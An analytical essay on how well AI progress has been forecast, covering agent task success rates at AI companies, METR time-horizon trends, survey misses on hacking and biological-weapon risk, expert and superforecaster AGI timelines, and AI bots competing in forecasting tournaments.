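Progress inside AI companies has been just as uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's agents contribute to its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates also varied widely by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

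These figures fit badly with METR's. If the best model in April had an even chance of completing tasks of about 17 hours, OpenAI's agents should have done far better than 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours six months later. The measurements differ in several ways, but METR offers a likely explanation. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a program that marks the result, and agents do worse on messier work. Agents also lack the background knowledge of someone who has worked on a project for years. A forecaster who extends METR's trend is therefore predicting performance on tidy tasks, and must also estimate how much real work is like that.

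Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

AI's uneven abilities may help explain this steadiness. Suppose a research project consists of two equal parts, and AI makes one of them ten times faster but cannot help with the other. The project then takes 55 per cent as long as before. If AI does the first part instantly, the project still takes half as long as before. Even a large further improvement in one ability therefore changes the total time little until the others catch up. When they do, the project could speed up suddenly, and a forecaster who had watched only the total time would have had little warning.

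### What the smooth lines prove

Defenders of mapping can point to the straight line on Epoch AI's index, and critics can point to Navier–Stokes. But smooth totals and surprising parts are what anyone should expect from an average, whether or not the technology space can be mapped. Suppose an index averages 25 abilities, and each of them ends the year about 10 points above or below its forecast, at random. The errors largely cancel, and the index will typically miss by only

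10 / √25 = 2 points

Real errors cancel out less than this because the same improvements affect many abilities at once. Still, a smooth index is weak evidence that anyone understands the abilities it measures.

A trend line also differs from a map because it shows dates but no dependencies. AI can prove theorems without being able to wire a house, and could equally do the reverse, so a tech tree would not have specified which would come first. The researchers' mistake about mathematics is evidence against people's sense of which branch will advance fastest, but not against claims about which technologies depend on which.

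Forecasters did identify the dangerous abilities in advance, which matters more here because Ćirković wants a map of dangers. AI 2027 predicted that the leading model of late 2025 would be a good hacker and able to give terrorists substantial help with biological weapons, and both predictions held up fairly well in the writers' own grading. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also knew what to watch for, but they underestimated the dangers. Their largest miss among the five tests was on hacking, at 20 percentage points. They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which it did.

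Epoch AI attributes part of the error to some respondents' expectation that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. On biology, many respondents correctly argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but overlooked how much models could help beginners with known ones. This oversight resembles what Kauffman describes, since the danger came from a new group of people using existing knowledge. A coarse map with an entry for "AI that helps people make biological weapons" would still have covered this danger. Governments could have used the entry to decide what to prepare for, but not to work out that they had less than a year.

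### What people expect now

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

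These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that it does not happen this century. Including that chance gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, with even odds around 2057. That year is close to the 2060 that Karnofsky gave in 2021 for a somewhat different milestone.

The panel's short-term answers are harder to defend. Its experts forecast the longest software task on which AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a new model at 3.1 hours. The experts did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or six months at METR's recent rate and nine months at its slower long-run rate. The results from 2022 suggest that the experts should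 have given more weight to the trend, though they may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown.

The superforecasters have changed their views more than the experts have. In 2022 they were much more sceptical about AI than the experts, but by 2026 they expected both eight-hour tasks and AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. Their average rating of how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, rose from 7.5 to 7.9 in nine months.

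People who forecast AI for a living expect much faster progress than the panel does. The AI Futures Project predicts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One of its forecasters gives this a 60 per cent chance by January 2030, if nothing except technical difficulty slows the work. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, because AI could replace programmers long before it outperformed lawyers and teachers.

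Forecasters have tended to make revisions like Kokotajlo's in the same direction at around the same time. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, nearly everyone in its sample who revised a forecast during 2025 moved it later, and everyone who revised one between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, and they all saw the same new models. But if one year's releases can move a forecast for the 2030s by more than a year, and the next year's can move it back, the exact date deserves little trust.

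### Machines as forecasters

AI systems have themselves become good at forecasting. Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. In summer 2026, the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than the bots (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time, so the result was a statistical tie.

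The bots' score against the professionals was −11 in the third quarter of 2024, −9 in the fourth, −18 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20 in the second. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected the bots to fall further behind, but by spring 2026 their score was −1. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He describes his change of mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), where he says that AI's success with open mathematical problems removed one of his reasons for doubt.

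Another comparison suggests the same conclusion but is open to an objection. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie. On some questions, however, the forecasters are given the current price from a betting market, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than the price they were given and that none had clearly beaten it, so a program that copied the price would have matched or beaten nearly all of them.

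The best bots' scores give little reason to trust their answers about which technologies will be dangerous in 2060. In the spring contest run by Metaculus, all 297 scored questions concerned events between January and May 2026. A forecaster can do well over a few months by knowing the news and how often similar events have happened, because most things stay as they are. What is dangerous decades from now may depend on technologies that nobody has named. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions also showed no correlation with their views on the risks of this century, so identifying the best short-range forecasters would not have shown whose long-range estimates to believe.

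Bots have one advantage over human forecasters, because their makers can control what they know. Researchers could ask a language model trained only on text written before 1990 to describe the technologies of 2020, what each would require, and which would be dangerous. They could run it thousands of times and score these 30-year forecasts the same week. The model would be weaker than current ones because it would have far less text to learn from.
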